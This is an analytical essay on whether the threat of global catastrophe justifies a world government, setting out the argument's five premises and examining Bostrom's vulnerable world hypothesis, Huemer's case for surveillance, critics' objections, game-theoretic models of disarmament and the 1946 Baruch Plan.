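# Can the threat of global catastrophe justify a world government? The argument and its burden of proof

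## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

A world government would be a single authority with the power to make and enforce law over every state and person. None exists, but the idea is old. Dante wanted one monarch over all kings. Kant, writing in 1795, preferred a league of free republics because he expected a universal monarchy to decay into despotism and then anarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts that Albert Einstein and many atomic scientists campaigned for a world authority over nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Cold War ended those hopes, and scholars did not seriously return to the subject until the early 2000s.

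Some advocates of world government care most about poverty or global justice, while others mainly want to prevent a disaster. The second group makes the catastrophe argument, which holds that a threat to civilisation or human survival justifies sweeping central power, in this case over the whole world. They argue that a nuclear war, runaway climate change or some future invention could wreck civilisation. Separate states will not prevent this, in their view, because each looks after its own interests, but a single authority over all of them could. They conclude that the world should accept the loss of national independence, which is serious, because ruin would be worse.

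In *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism* (2019), Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that humanity faces problems "we cannot solve unless we resort to a world government", and that time is short. The same pattern of reasoning can support kinds of power other than a world government. In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), Huemer used it to argue for a state that watches everyone closely.

### The five premises

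The ordinary version runs several claims together. Taken apart, it has five premises.

1. The threat premise: a danger to civilisation or to human survival is real.
2. The necessity premise: nothing less than a world government would remove the danger.
3. The success premise: a world government would remove it.
4. The transition premise: people can set up a world government at acceptable risk.
5. The balance premise: what a world government saves outweighs what it costs.

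Writers on the subject use two thresholds for how bad the danger in the threat premise must be. The first is a global catastrophe, which devastates civilisation. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which argues from dangerous inventions, sets this threshold at the death of 15 per cent of humanity or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's eight billion people is 1.2 billion deaths, which as a share of population is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu.

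An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. The second kind need not kill anyone. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) gives the example of a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world and keeps most future people in misery. Such a regime might leave population and output intact, and so never reach Bostrom's threshold for a global catastrophe. A war that killed a billion people and left survivors who rebuilt within a century or two would be a global catastrophe, but probably not an existential one.

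The difference affects what an advocate has to defend. Almost everyone wants to prevent a billion deaths, whatever they think about the distant future. An advocate who appeals to extinction usually relies on the further claim that losing all later generations would be enormously bad. Greaves points out that this claim depends on disputed questions in population ethics. Evidence about one threshold also does not automatically apply to the other, since even a good estimate of the chance of nuclear war leaves open how likely such a war is to end humanity.

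Advocates defend the necessity premise mainly by pointing to a collective action problem, in which each party gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. Suppose that ten states can each cut their emissions at a cost of 3, and that each cut brings a benefit of 1 to every state, including the one that makes it. A state that cuts pays 3 and gets back 1 from its own cut, which leaves it 2 worse off than not cutting, whatever the other nine do. If all ten cut, each pays 3 and receives 10, a gain of 7. If each government follows its own interest, no state cuts and none gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes the general pattern, in which members of a group leave the work to one another and may all end up worse off. An authority above the states could change these incentives by fining any state that didn't cut.

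This shows that states face a temptation, but not that they always give in to it or that only a government can help them resist. Bostrom mentions in passing that countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons, which were destroying the ozone layer, under a treaty, the Montreal Protocol. A world government could presumably have banned these gases too, but countries didn't need one to phase them out.

The word "solution" tends to blur the difference between what is necessary and what would succeed. Campbell Craig avoids this in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008). The advocates he describes do not expect a world government to end global warming or terrorism easily, just as national governments have not ended pollution or crime. They hold that only a world government *can* solve such problems. But showing that nothing else would work does not show that a world government would. An operation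 may be the only treatment with any chance of curing a patient and still fail nine times in ten.

The word "remove" also needs care. For many threats, it would be enough for a world government to cut the risk to a tolerable level, just as people live with the murders that police fail to prevent. But when a single failure would cause the catastrophe, such as the release of an engineered plague by one group, the tolerable level is very low, so the success premise is harder to establish.

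The transition premise concerns transition risk, which is the danger created by trying to set up a world government, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Rousseau, commenting on an eighteenth-century plan for a European federation, thought that only a revolution could establish one, and that it might "do more harm in the moment than it would guard against for ages". Luis Cabrera, who favours a world state, similarly warns that with rapid integration the cure "may well be worse than the disease" (quoted in Pavković 2015, *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation?*). A failed attempt could be the worst case, since it might cause a war without producing a world government.

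The balance premise is separate because a world government could be founded painlessly and still not be worth having. Its drawbacks include the loss of national self-government, the loss of variety in laws and ways of life, and the chance that the government becomes tyrannical. Lock-in makes the risk of tyranny more serious. The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines value lock-in as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future can no longer change, and the same idea applies to a regime that nobody can remove. People have outlived many bad governments because other countries defeated those governments, sheltered their exiles or showed that things could be done differently, but under a world government there would be no other countries to do this.

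### Three conclusions that look alike

A person can accept much of this without concluding that the world should have one government now. The weakest conclusion is that there is a pro tanto reason for a world government. A pro tanto reason counts in favour of an action, but other reasons can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but will embarrass someone, which is a reason not to. If the embarrassment weighs more, one ought not to tell the joke, but its being funny still counts in favour of telling it.

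This pro tanto conclusion requires only some chance that the threat is real and some prospect that a world government would reduce it. It holds even if a treaty would work just as well with fewer drawbacks, because a world government's usefulness would still count in its favor. Bostrom claims no more than this for the argument from dangerous inventions, and leaves open whether strong global governance would be desirable all things considered.

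The conditional conclusion, that it would be right to create a world government if the threat were confirmed, is more demanding. It assumes the threat premise, but the other four still need defending, and the wording often tacitly assumes some of them. Bostrom writes that people who value living in a sovereign state may reasonably prefer a world government if the alternative is something as terrible as a nuclear holocaust. That is hard to deny, but "the alternative" leaves only two options, a world government or the holocaust, and so assumes the necessity premise as well as the threat. It also assumes that the world government would prevent the holocaust.

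The act-now conclusion is that it is right to create a world government today. It requires all five premises to be true of the world as it is, and a good reason not to wait. Waiting might bring better evidence or a less burdensome remedy, but it might also leave too little time to act. This is why both Bostrom and Tännsjö stress how slowly states reach agreement.

Evidence for the pro tanto conclusion can be mistaken for evidence for the act-now conclusion. Suppose a scientific panel finds that a new laboratory method has raised the yearly chance of a man-made pandemic that devastates civilisation from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. The finding is sound, and a minister announces that it has settled the case for a world government. If the strength of the reason grows roughly in proportion to the likelihood of the danger, as Bostrom suggests for the inventions case, the pro tanto reason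 is now about ten times as strong. But this does not establish the act-now conclusion, because the panel did not study whether licensing the laboratories would be enough. It also has no data on whether a world government would catch the people who misuse the method, or on how many states would fight to stay out of one.

### What counts as a world government

The meaning of the remedy can shift in a similar way. "Global governance" covers any arrangement by which states settle common problems, from treaties and agencies up to a world government, and writers use the term for different points on that range. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne-Marie Slaughter means collective regulation "without coercion" through networks of officials from many countries. Bostrom uses the same term for an institution that could impose its will on any nation. *The Time of Perils* (2025)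 uses "world system of governance" for a set of institutions and norms that can settle disputes and ease great-power rivalry, which might or might not amount to a government. So agreeing that the world needs better global governance commits a reader to very little until someone specifies the kind.

The power to enforce rules distinguishes a state from a looser political organisation. In *The Universal Republic*, Koenig-Archibugi (2024) treats a political organisation as a state if it can make binding rules on an important range of matters, compel obedience when necessary, and raise the resources it needs through some form of taxation. Kant's league fails this test by design, since its members keep their freedom and the league acquires no power like that of a state. The United Nations also fails it, because it can neither tax people nor reliably compel its strongest members.

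A federation with limited powers is harder to classify. Its central bodies can enforce law on a few subjects, such as armaments, while the member states keep the final say on everything else. The United World Federalists, founded in 1947, wanted something like this. Koenig-Archibugi allows that a world state could share its powers with lower levels, and the philosopher Thomas Pogge has proposed a scheme in which neither level is supreme on every question. Tännsjö objects that somebody must decide which level handles a question, and that unless the centre can enforce that decision, the federation falls back into disorder. If he is right, a limited federation either grows into a full world government or does not last. But if Pogge's scheme can work, such a federation is an alternative to world government, and advocates of a government with general powers have to explain why controlling a few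 dangerous things would not be enough.

Domination by one state is also distinct from world government. A superpower might grow strong enough to forbid every other country to build a certain weapon. It would control the others by force without being a common authority over them, and its leaders would answer, at best, to its own citizens. Bostrom concedes that such dominance would in theory be enough to deal with dangerous inventions if the superpower could impose a rescue plan in an emergency. Hardly anyone who campaigns for world government wants that. But if it would work, the necessity premise is false as it stands, and an advocate has to claim instead that every alternative is either inadequate or worse than world government.

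Everyone in the debate therefore has to mean the same institution by "world government" in every premise. When John Rawls rejected world government, he meant a unified regime with the legal powers that central governments normally exercise. An advocate may reply that nobody is proposing that, and describe a modest body with a few inspectors. This body would restrict freedom less, which makes the balance premise easier to defend, but it may be too weak to stop a determined great power, which makes the success premise harder to defend. Giving it an army reverses both effects, so an advocate who assumes inspectors when weighing the loss of freedom and an army when predicting success has not defended either institution.

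### Infeasible, undesirable, unnecessary

Critics of world government usually reply that it is infeasible, undesirable and unnecessary. Tanyi's introduction to a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Papers* on the subject groups their reasons under these three claims, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The claims do not correspond neatly to the five premises.

Those who call a world government infeasible usually mean that territorial states dominate the world and will not give up their power, which denies the transition premise. Koenig-Archibugi separates the question of whether a world state is achievable from whether it would be viable once it existed. Doubts about viability challenge the success premise. Rawls, for example, feared a "fragile empire" whose regions kept rising in revolt, and such a government would not protect anyone for long.

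Critics argue that a world government is undesirable because it could become a global tyranny or force one culture on everybody. This objection bears on the balance premise, but it is incomplete on its own. A world government could be bad and still be better than a nuclear war, so critics need to compare the two, just as advocates do.

Calling a world government "unnecessary" should mean only that lesser measures would suffice, which denies the necessity premise. Tanyi uses the word for two complaints: that other responses, such as stronger regional cooperation, would be better, and that a world government would be ineffective. The second complaint challenges the success premise, and it would stand even if no other response would work. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* combines several of these points, arguing that a world government is probably not needed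 for the world's major problems, might make matters worse, and at its worst would be a tyranny no one could escape.

Some critics combine two of the objections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Kai Nielsen saw a paradox in that the conditions needed to found a good world government would also make it unnecessary. Governments willing to hand over their armies peacefully would presumably be willing to keep a disarmament treaty. Whatever makes the transition easier therefore makes it harder to believe that a world government is necessary. Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, gives reason to think the paradox is overstated, because goodwill at the founding does not bind later governments, and someone would still have to restrain a state that broke its word.

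All three objections are compatible with the threat premise. A critic can accept the highest estimate of the risk of nuclear war and still think that a world government is out of reach or would not work. Further evidence of danger will persuade such a critic only to the extent that it changes the balance of harms. The evidence on the remaining premises is thin for both sides, so much depends on who has the burden of proof, that is, whose claim fails if neither side has enough evidence.

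## Bostrom's argument from dangerous inventions

Bostrom argues from dangers that nobody has invented yet, whereas most people who want a world government for fear of catastrophe have a known danger in mind, usually nuclear war. LessWrong's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* finds an early form of his worry in a speech Bertrand Russell gave to the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But nobody had defined it precisely before Bostrom's 2019 paper, and a good deal of the argument depends on the definition.

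### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck, since people have not been especially careful about what they draw. They also cannot put a ball back, because they cannot choose to forget how to make something.

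To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom changes one fact about physics. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

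Szilard would want to keep this secret. But if he asked other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, few would listen, and if he told them why, he would be spreading the secret himself. Suppose he persuades the American government to ban nuclear physics. University departments close, and the physicists who lost their jobs try to work out what the danger was. Some guess right, and one of them talks, or a scientist in another country discovers it independently. In the optimistic scenario, after the first few cities are destroyed, governments seize batteries and window panes, pay informants and execute people on the spot for owning the wrong materials. They still lose many cities to extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what would happen. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger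 returns as soon as the survivors relearn how to make glass and electricity.

The story is made up, so it is no evidence that such an invention exists. It does show that people in 1933 could not have known beforehand that bombs would be hard to make. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) gives some reasons to take this seriously. A one-kilotonne explosion releases about as much energy as 50,000 dollars' worth of electricity, so the energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. Knowledgeable people also misjudged the real bomb. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the American naval academy, predicted that it would never go off, speaking "as an expert in explosives".

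Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide by taking its oxygen, and the first chemist to make a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole surface alight. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations. If the scenario is physically possible, the planet would seem safe until its inhabitants learned enough chemistry to destroy it.

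### What the hypothesis states

In terms of the urn, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that there is at least one black ball in it. Bostrom's exact version is a conditional. If technological development continues, the world will at some point reach a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". By that condition he means the present state of the world, which he describes by three features:

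1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
2. Limited global governance. States have no reliable way to solve their common problems when vital security interests are at stake.
3. Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

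Devastation here means a global catastrophe, though a stricter version of the hypothesis would require an existential one. Bostrom prefers the lower threshold because he wants to know when the danger outweighs reasonable objections to drastic remedies, and he thinks a catastrophe well short of extinction would outweigh them.

Bostrom distinguishes four ways an invention could cause devastation. "Easy nukes" is his example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups gain the power of mass destruction. Nearly everyone would leave such a power alone, but he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual" who would use it. In a population of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. The more damage a technology does, the harder it can be to use and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to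 build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a germ in that year that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years, because only one group anywhere would have to succeed.

"Safe first strike", a Type-2a vulnerability, involves only ordinary motives. From the mid-1960s each superpower had enough well-protected nuclear weapons, many of them on submarines, to retaliate after any attack, so neither could gain much by attacking first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have come through fairly well and the other would have lost everything. Each government, knowing that the other could see this too, would have had a strong reason to strike first.

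In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each cause a small part of the harm. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming". If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, emissions now expected to cause a rise of 3 degrees might cause one of 15 or 20. Drivers and factory owners would still have the same small incentives to emit as they do today. He suspects that half the world's population would do such harm to save as little as 1 per cent of their income, or even less.

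A Type-0 vulnerability leads to disaster by accident, through bad luck and not rivalry. The people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had all been cooperating perfectly. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. American scientists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

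### How the other remedies drop out

Bostrom sees four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing the mix of human motives, building extremely effective policing, and building effective global governance. He argues that the first two can only help at the margins.

Stopping technological development altogether would mean ending nearly all inventive work everywhere, and Bostrom thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He thinks it makes more sense to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For instance, researchers could avoid developing a cheaper method of enriching uranium and work on detecting disease outbreaks instead. This can delay the danger, but won't remove it if an attack stays much easier than the defence against it.

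Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk from easy nukes. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many people it would take to destroy civilisation with a given invention. Suppose the residual contains 10,000 people, and the number needed could be anywhere from one to 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. Cutting the residual to 5,000 helps only if the number needed lies between 5,000 and 10,000. That range covers about 0.3 of the four factors of ten, so the risk falls by about 7.5 per cent. Motives matter more where only a few states have the dangerous weapon. A safe first strike would be much less worrying between two countries that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

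Each of the more familiar precautions fails in at least one scenario. Censorship does not stop a scientist elsewhere from making the same discovery. Controls on materials work for plutonium but would not work for glass and batteries. The threat of punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Caution by one laboratory or government achieves little if its rivals continue.

The remaining remedies are policing and governance. Very effective policing could deal with easy nukes if states caught every plotter in time. It would not help with a safe first strike, because the states themselves would be the danger. An effective global authority could order them to dismantle their weapons and send inspectors to check. It could also make every state cut its emissions. Some threats would require both remedies. If one malicious person anywhere could start a plague that killed billions, it would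 be intolerable for even one state to leave its citizens unwatched. Bostrom compares a country that refused to watch them, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. The argument then comes close to being one for world government, because somebody has to be able to overrule that country.

Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones send a continuous encrypted recording to computers, which classify what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the recording goes to a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station", who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Bostrom chose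 the Orwellian names to remind readers of how else people might use the system. He estimates that it would cost about 140 dollars per person per year, which is less than 1 per cent of world output.

### Building it before the threat appears

Bostrom doubts that the world could wait until a black ball turns up and still have time to set up the necessary institutions. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and humanity spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear weapons, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Governments might have tried harder if the risk had been greater, but he thinks it unwise to count on that. Negotiations drag on, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. The warning could also be very short. A leading laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger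 might explain the next week how anyone could use it for mass destruction. Surveillance on the scale of the Panopticon would take many years to build, but in a bad case the world might have only hours or days.

Bostrom suggests that states could build such a system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would carry a risk even if nobody intended to turn the key, but adds that a careful project in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one during a crisis.

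The timing argument matters because it could turn the conditional conclusion into a reason to act now. It is a good reason to start early on anything that takes a long time to build. That includes disease monitoring, better air filters and the vetting of laboratory staff as well as worldwide surveillance, so the argument does not favour a world government over lesser measures. If anything, the slowness of diplomacy is a problem for advocates of world government, since states that need decades to agree on a single class of weapon would presumably need longer to agree on a common government.

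The argument also depends on there being little warning. A commenter on Huemer's essay objected that no technology is likely to go from a low threat to a world-ending one overnight, and that smaller attacks would come first. Bostrom accepts that some vulnerabilities would become apparent this way. In the easy nukes scenario, he expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. So the case for acting early is strongest for threats whose first use would cause a global catastrophe, such as a plague that kills billions from one release.

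### What Bostrom concludes

Bostrom claims only a pro tanto reason for stronger policing and global governance, having said almost nothing about their drawbacks. He does not say that the world should have a world government or a Panopticon. He regards the hypothesis itself as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Readers still disagree about how much Bostrom recommends. In an online discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Tabarrok's essay against a global surveillance state, one commenter protested that critics keep treating Bostrom's analysis as advocacy. Tabarrok pointed to the summary at the top of Bostrom's paper, which says that civilisation would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to deal with inventions like easy nukes. The quotation is accurate, but it describes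 only what that capacity would require, and Bostrom doesn't say whether the world ought to have it.

The powers he proposes are also narrow. His argument supports policing that can stop acts almost everybody abhors, and a global authority that can prevent great-power wars, halt arms races and handle the worst collective action problems. It does not support a world government that also runs trade policy or redistributes income, except where this would help with those tasks. It does not require the authority to be legitimate, so a dominant superpower would satisfy it. Advocates of a democratic world federation would need other arguments for making it democratic and for giving it most of its powers. He suggests starting with partial steps, such as tracking dangerous materials, screening people who work in certain laboratories and strengthening the treaty against biological weapons.

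### Does the conclusion follow?

The conclusion that the world must leave its default condition to be safe follows easily, because the hypothesis is that devastation is extremely likely unless it does. The difficulty lies entirely in showing that the hypothesis is true. This requires evidence both that someone could invent something terrible and that nothing compatible with the default condition would contain it.

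Tabarrok and his critic ran into this problem in their exchange. Tabarrok argued that cheap vaccines or good protective equipment could defeat an engineered plague without surveillance. The critic replied that a Type-1 vulnerability is by definition one that devastates civilisation by default, so anyone who assumes such a plague has assumed that protective equipment won't save us. Both points are fair. The definition does rule out an effective vaccine, so to show that there is a Type-1 vulnerability, someone must find out whether a vaccine would work, as well as whether a deadly germ has become easy to make.

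Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 per cent chance that people will one day be able to make such a germ at home, and that if they can, there is a 20 per cent chance that vaccines, air filters and controls on suppliers will all prove inadequate. Then this germ makes the hypothesis 10 per cent likely. The pro tanto reason weakens in proportion, so an advocate who used the 50 per cent figure would overstate the reason fivefold.

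That probability is hard to measure. Tabarrok notes that statistics cannot settle it until somebody draws a black ball or the urn is empty. Nielsen agrees that the hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense, because it concerns all possible future technologies, but he thinks that knowledge of fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics can still make it more or less plausible. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which it is extremely unlikely that any technology will make ruin nearly inevitable, even under the default condition. Many positions lie between the two. Someone could reject both hypotheses and still believe that new inventions will add a few percentage points to the risk of catastrophe each century, which would be alarming.

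The world might leave the default condition by changing any one of its three features far enough, and stronger global governance would change only one. For easy nukes, very good policing by each state might be enough, as long as every state took part. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks Bostrom gave up too soon on changing people's motives. He argues that the apocalyptic residual has no fixed membership, and that totalitarian rule helps to create it by filling people with hatred or despair. If so, oppressive surveillance could produce more of the people it is meant to catch. Ćirković also finds the opening clause about technological development ambiguous, because technology could continue to develop while people steered it away from the black balls.

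The argument also depends on what counts as a "general" solution. Bostrom rejects censorship, control of materials, deterrence and caution as general solutions because each would fail to stop some conceivable invention. This test is very demanding, and neither policing nor governance passes it alone, since policing cannot stop a safe first strike and governance without policing cannot stop a lone bomber. Even for the two together, he claims only that they would handle most vulnerabilities. Type-0 accidents would remain, because by definition they would happen even if everyone cooperated. He does not assess the rejected measures in combination, as he does policing and governance. Controls on materials, vetted laboratories, early detection and fast vaccines might together stop many of the threats that each would miss alone.

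A government that faces one known danger, such as a particular germ that requires particular equipment, can ask for much less than protection against every possible weapon. Bostrom himself suggests that instead of selling DNA synthesis machines to anyone who wants one, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order. The more definite the threat, the more likely a specific measure will be enough. A general capacity for protection makes most sense for someone worried mainly about surprises, who has the least evidence about what would work.

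### Huemer's missing option

A year later, the philosopher Michael Huemer reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He presents it as hard for libertarians to answer, and he is clearly uncomfortable making it. He says that technologies tend to become more powerful and cheaper to use, and that almost any of them can be used for harm as well as good. If this continues long enough, a single person will be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily. At least one of eight billion people will want to, so he expects that humanity would then be wiped out almost immediately. Because he places enormous value on the lives of future generations, even a small chance of this matters a great deal to him.

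He then lists four options. People could restrict the most dangerous technologies, as they do with nuclear weapons, but in future there may be too many to foresee. They could build defences, but again there may be too many threats to foresee, and destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. He recalls that the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that if they built a missile shield, the United States would build more missiles, because missiles cost less than the means to stop them. The third option is to watch everyone all the time, including government officials. The fourth is "A better alternative . . . ?", which he asks his readers to fill in.

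Some of them proposed better moral education. Huemer answered that culture and law already make murder rare, but that even rare murders would be too many if every murderer could kill everybody. Another suggested monitoring the dangerous machines instead of the people, but Huemer thought people would find a way to disable the monitor. Others objected that governments are themselves a threat to human survival. Huemer agreed, but thought humanity would last vastly longer if only the largest governments had a world-destroying device than if everyone had one.

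His answers are reasonable, but he argues by elimination, so his conclusion depends on having considered every serious option. It is weak evidence that he and a few dozen commenters on his blog could not think of a better one, and Huemer leaves open the possibility that one exists. More seriously, his main objection to restrictions and defences also applies to surveillance. If nobody can foresee the ways in which someone might destroy the world, the people watching may not recognise an attempt. Bostrom is more careful, saying that the feasibility of surveillance depends on how visible the preparations are and whether watchers could tell them apart from innocent activity.

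Huemer also stops short of a world government. His essay is about what a state may do to its own citizens, and he never explains who would monitor people in countries that declined to do so. But if one person anywhere can destroy everything, a state that monitors only its own population has not made anyone safe. To finish the argument, he would have to show that all states would cooperate or that something could compel them.

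### Is destruction getting easier?

Huemer's argument relies on a trend of ever smaller groups becoming able to do ever more harm. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that this trend exists. People often cite guns, germs, aircraft and computer hacking as examples, but Hanson had yet to see a data series showing the trend for any of them. He quoted the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how deadly weapons are in theory. The curve rises ever more steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons are about as deadly per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons take large teams to operate. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

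This is a problem for Huemer, who extrapolates from a trend to predict an individual able to destroy the world. It is less of a problem for Bostrom, because a black ball could come as a sudden jump. A chart of explosive power from 1930 would not have predicted the Hiroshima bomb. Still, without a trend we have one less reason to expect easy nukes, and the case for expecting them depends more on thought experiments.

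The lack of a trend is not very reassuring either. Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them, so small groups have had the motive but lacked the means. Kelly and Sandberg were writing in 2012 and 2018, and past death tolls are a poor guide to what newer tools in biology or computing would allow such a group to do.

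All of this concerns individuals and small groups. Hanson's missing data series has no bearing on the case of a safe first strike, since a few states are already known to have weapons that can devastate civilisation. In that case, an advocate of world government has to show that states with such weapons cannot restrain one another without an authority above them.

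## The argument that states cannot cooperate without a world state

The catastrophe argument can also start from dangers that already exist, such as nuclear war and climate change, without assuming that someone will invent a new technology that destroys civilization. Its advocates hold that states will keep failing to deal with these dangers until a higher authority makes them cooperate.

### How a penalty changes the best choice

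Suppose two rival states, A and B, must each decide whether to disarm. Each would most like to be the only armed state and least like to be the only disarmed one, but both prefer mutual disarmament to an arms race. The table shows each state's score for each outcome, with A's score first. Higher scores mean a state likes the outcome more.

| | B disarms | B stays armed |
|---|---|---|
| **A disarms** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
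| **A stays armed** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B disarms, A scores 3 by disarming and 4 by staying armed. If B stays armed, A scores 0 by disarming and 1 by staying armed. So A does better by staying armed whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both therefore stay armed and score 1, though each would have scored 3 if both had disarmed.

Now suppose that an authority above them takes 2 points from any state that stays armed.

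| | B disarms | B stays armed |
|---|---|---|
| **A disarms** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A stays armed** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

A now does better by disarming whether B disarms (3 rather than 2) or arms (0 rather than −1). Once both states disarm, neither incurs the penalty, and neither has had to become more trusting or generous.

With these scores, any penalty above 1 is enough if the authority catches every offender. If it catches only one in four, the penalty has to be above 4. An authority that polices something easy to hide, such as a few bombs, therefore needs very intrusive inspectors or very harsh punishments. It also has to be strong enough to impose those punishments, and punishing a state that has kept its nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war.

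In the table, the states choose only once. If they face the same choice repeatedly, each can threaten to rearm permanently as soon as the other cheats. A state that cheats then gains 1 point once but loses 2 in every later round, so cheating leaves it worse off on average if, after each round, the chance of another is more than one in three. Such threats can sometimes keep states cooperating without a world state. They don't work when a single betrayal could be decisive, because the victim may be unable to respond.

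The scores could also be wrong. A government might prefer mutual disarmament to being the only armed state, and keep its weapons only because it fears its rival will do the same. Good inspections might reassure such a government without any penalty for cheating. An advocate of world government has to show that real governments would rather be the only armed state, or that no inspection could reassure them. The closest thing to a test came in 1946.

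### The atomic scientists and the Baruch Plan

Bertrand Russell (1945), in *The Atomic Bomb*, predicted that a war in which both sides had atomic bombs would destroy every large city and leave small farming communities living as people did in the Dark Ages. "Either war or civilization must end", he wrote. To end war, he wanted an international authority with control of all uranium, the sole power to make atomic bombs, and enough troops to protect both. But he feared this was utopian, because the United States and the Soviet Union would each insist on keeping the means to exterminate the other, on the ground that the other could not be trusted.

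Albert Einstein also favored a world government. Time's *Einstein on Politics* quotes his view that war is inevitable "as long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power". He wanted the Americans to offer the secret of the bomb to a world government that they and the Soviets would help to found, rather than give it to the United Nations or the Soviet Union. Two years later, in *Atomic War or Peace*, Einstein (1947) complained that nobody had done anything since the first bomb to make the world safer from war.

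Leo Szilard, who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, also campaigned in public. The San Francisco Chronicle's *A Scientist's Peace Formula* (1947) reports his call for "a crusade for an organized world community". He was more guarded in a memorandum that tried to state what Einstein's committee of atomic scientists agreed on. Szilard (1947) wrote there that a world government would very likely be operating within a few generations, but would satisfactorily solve the problem of peace only if it had popular consent.

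The American government's Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946 proposed an international Atomic Development Agency with the sole right to mine and process uranium and to run reactors. The report was mainly the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, according to Common Dreams' *Oppenheimer and World Government*. The agency would have had authority over every state on this one subject, though it would not have been a world government.

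President Truman then asked Bernard Baruch, a veteran financier of the Democratic Party, to present a plan to the United Nations. Baruch made the terms stricter. The Americans would hand over no material or information until a thorough inspection system was complete. The Security Council would act at once against any country with a secret atomic project, and no member could veto the action. As Craig recounts in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, the Soviet Union had already begun such a project, and Stalin knew that the Americans were aware of it. If he signed, he would expose his country to a punishment he could not block, while the Americans still had their bombs. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote at the end of 1946, and the plan was never carried out.

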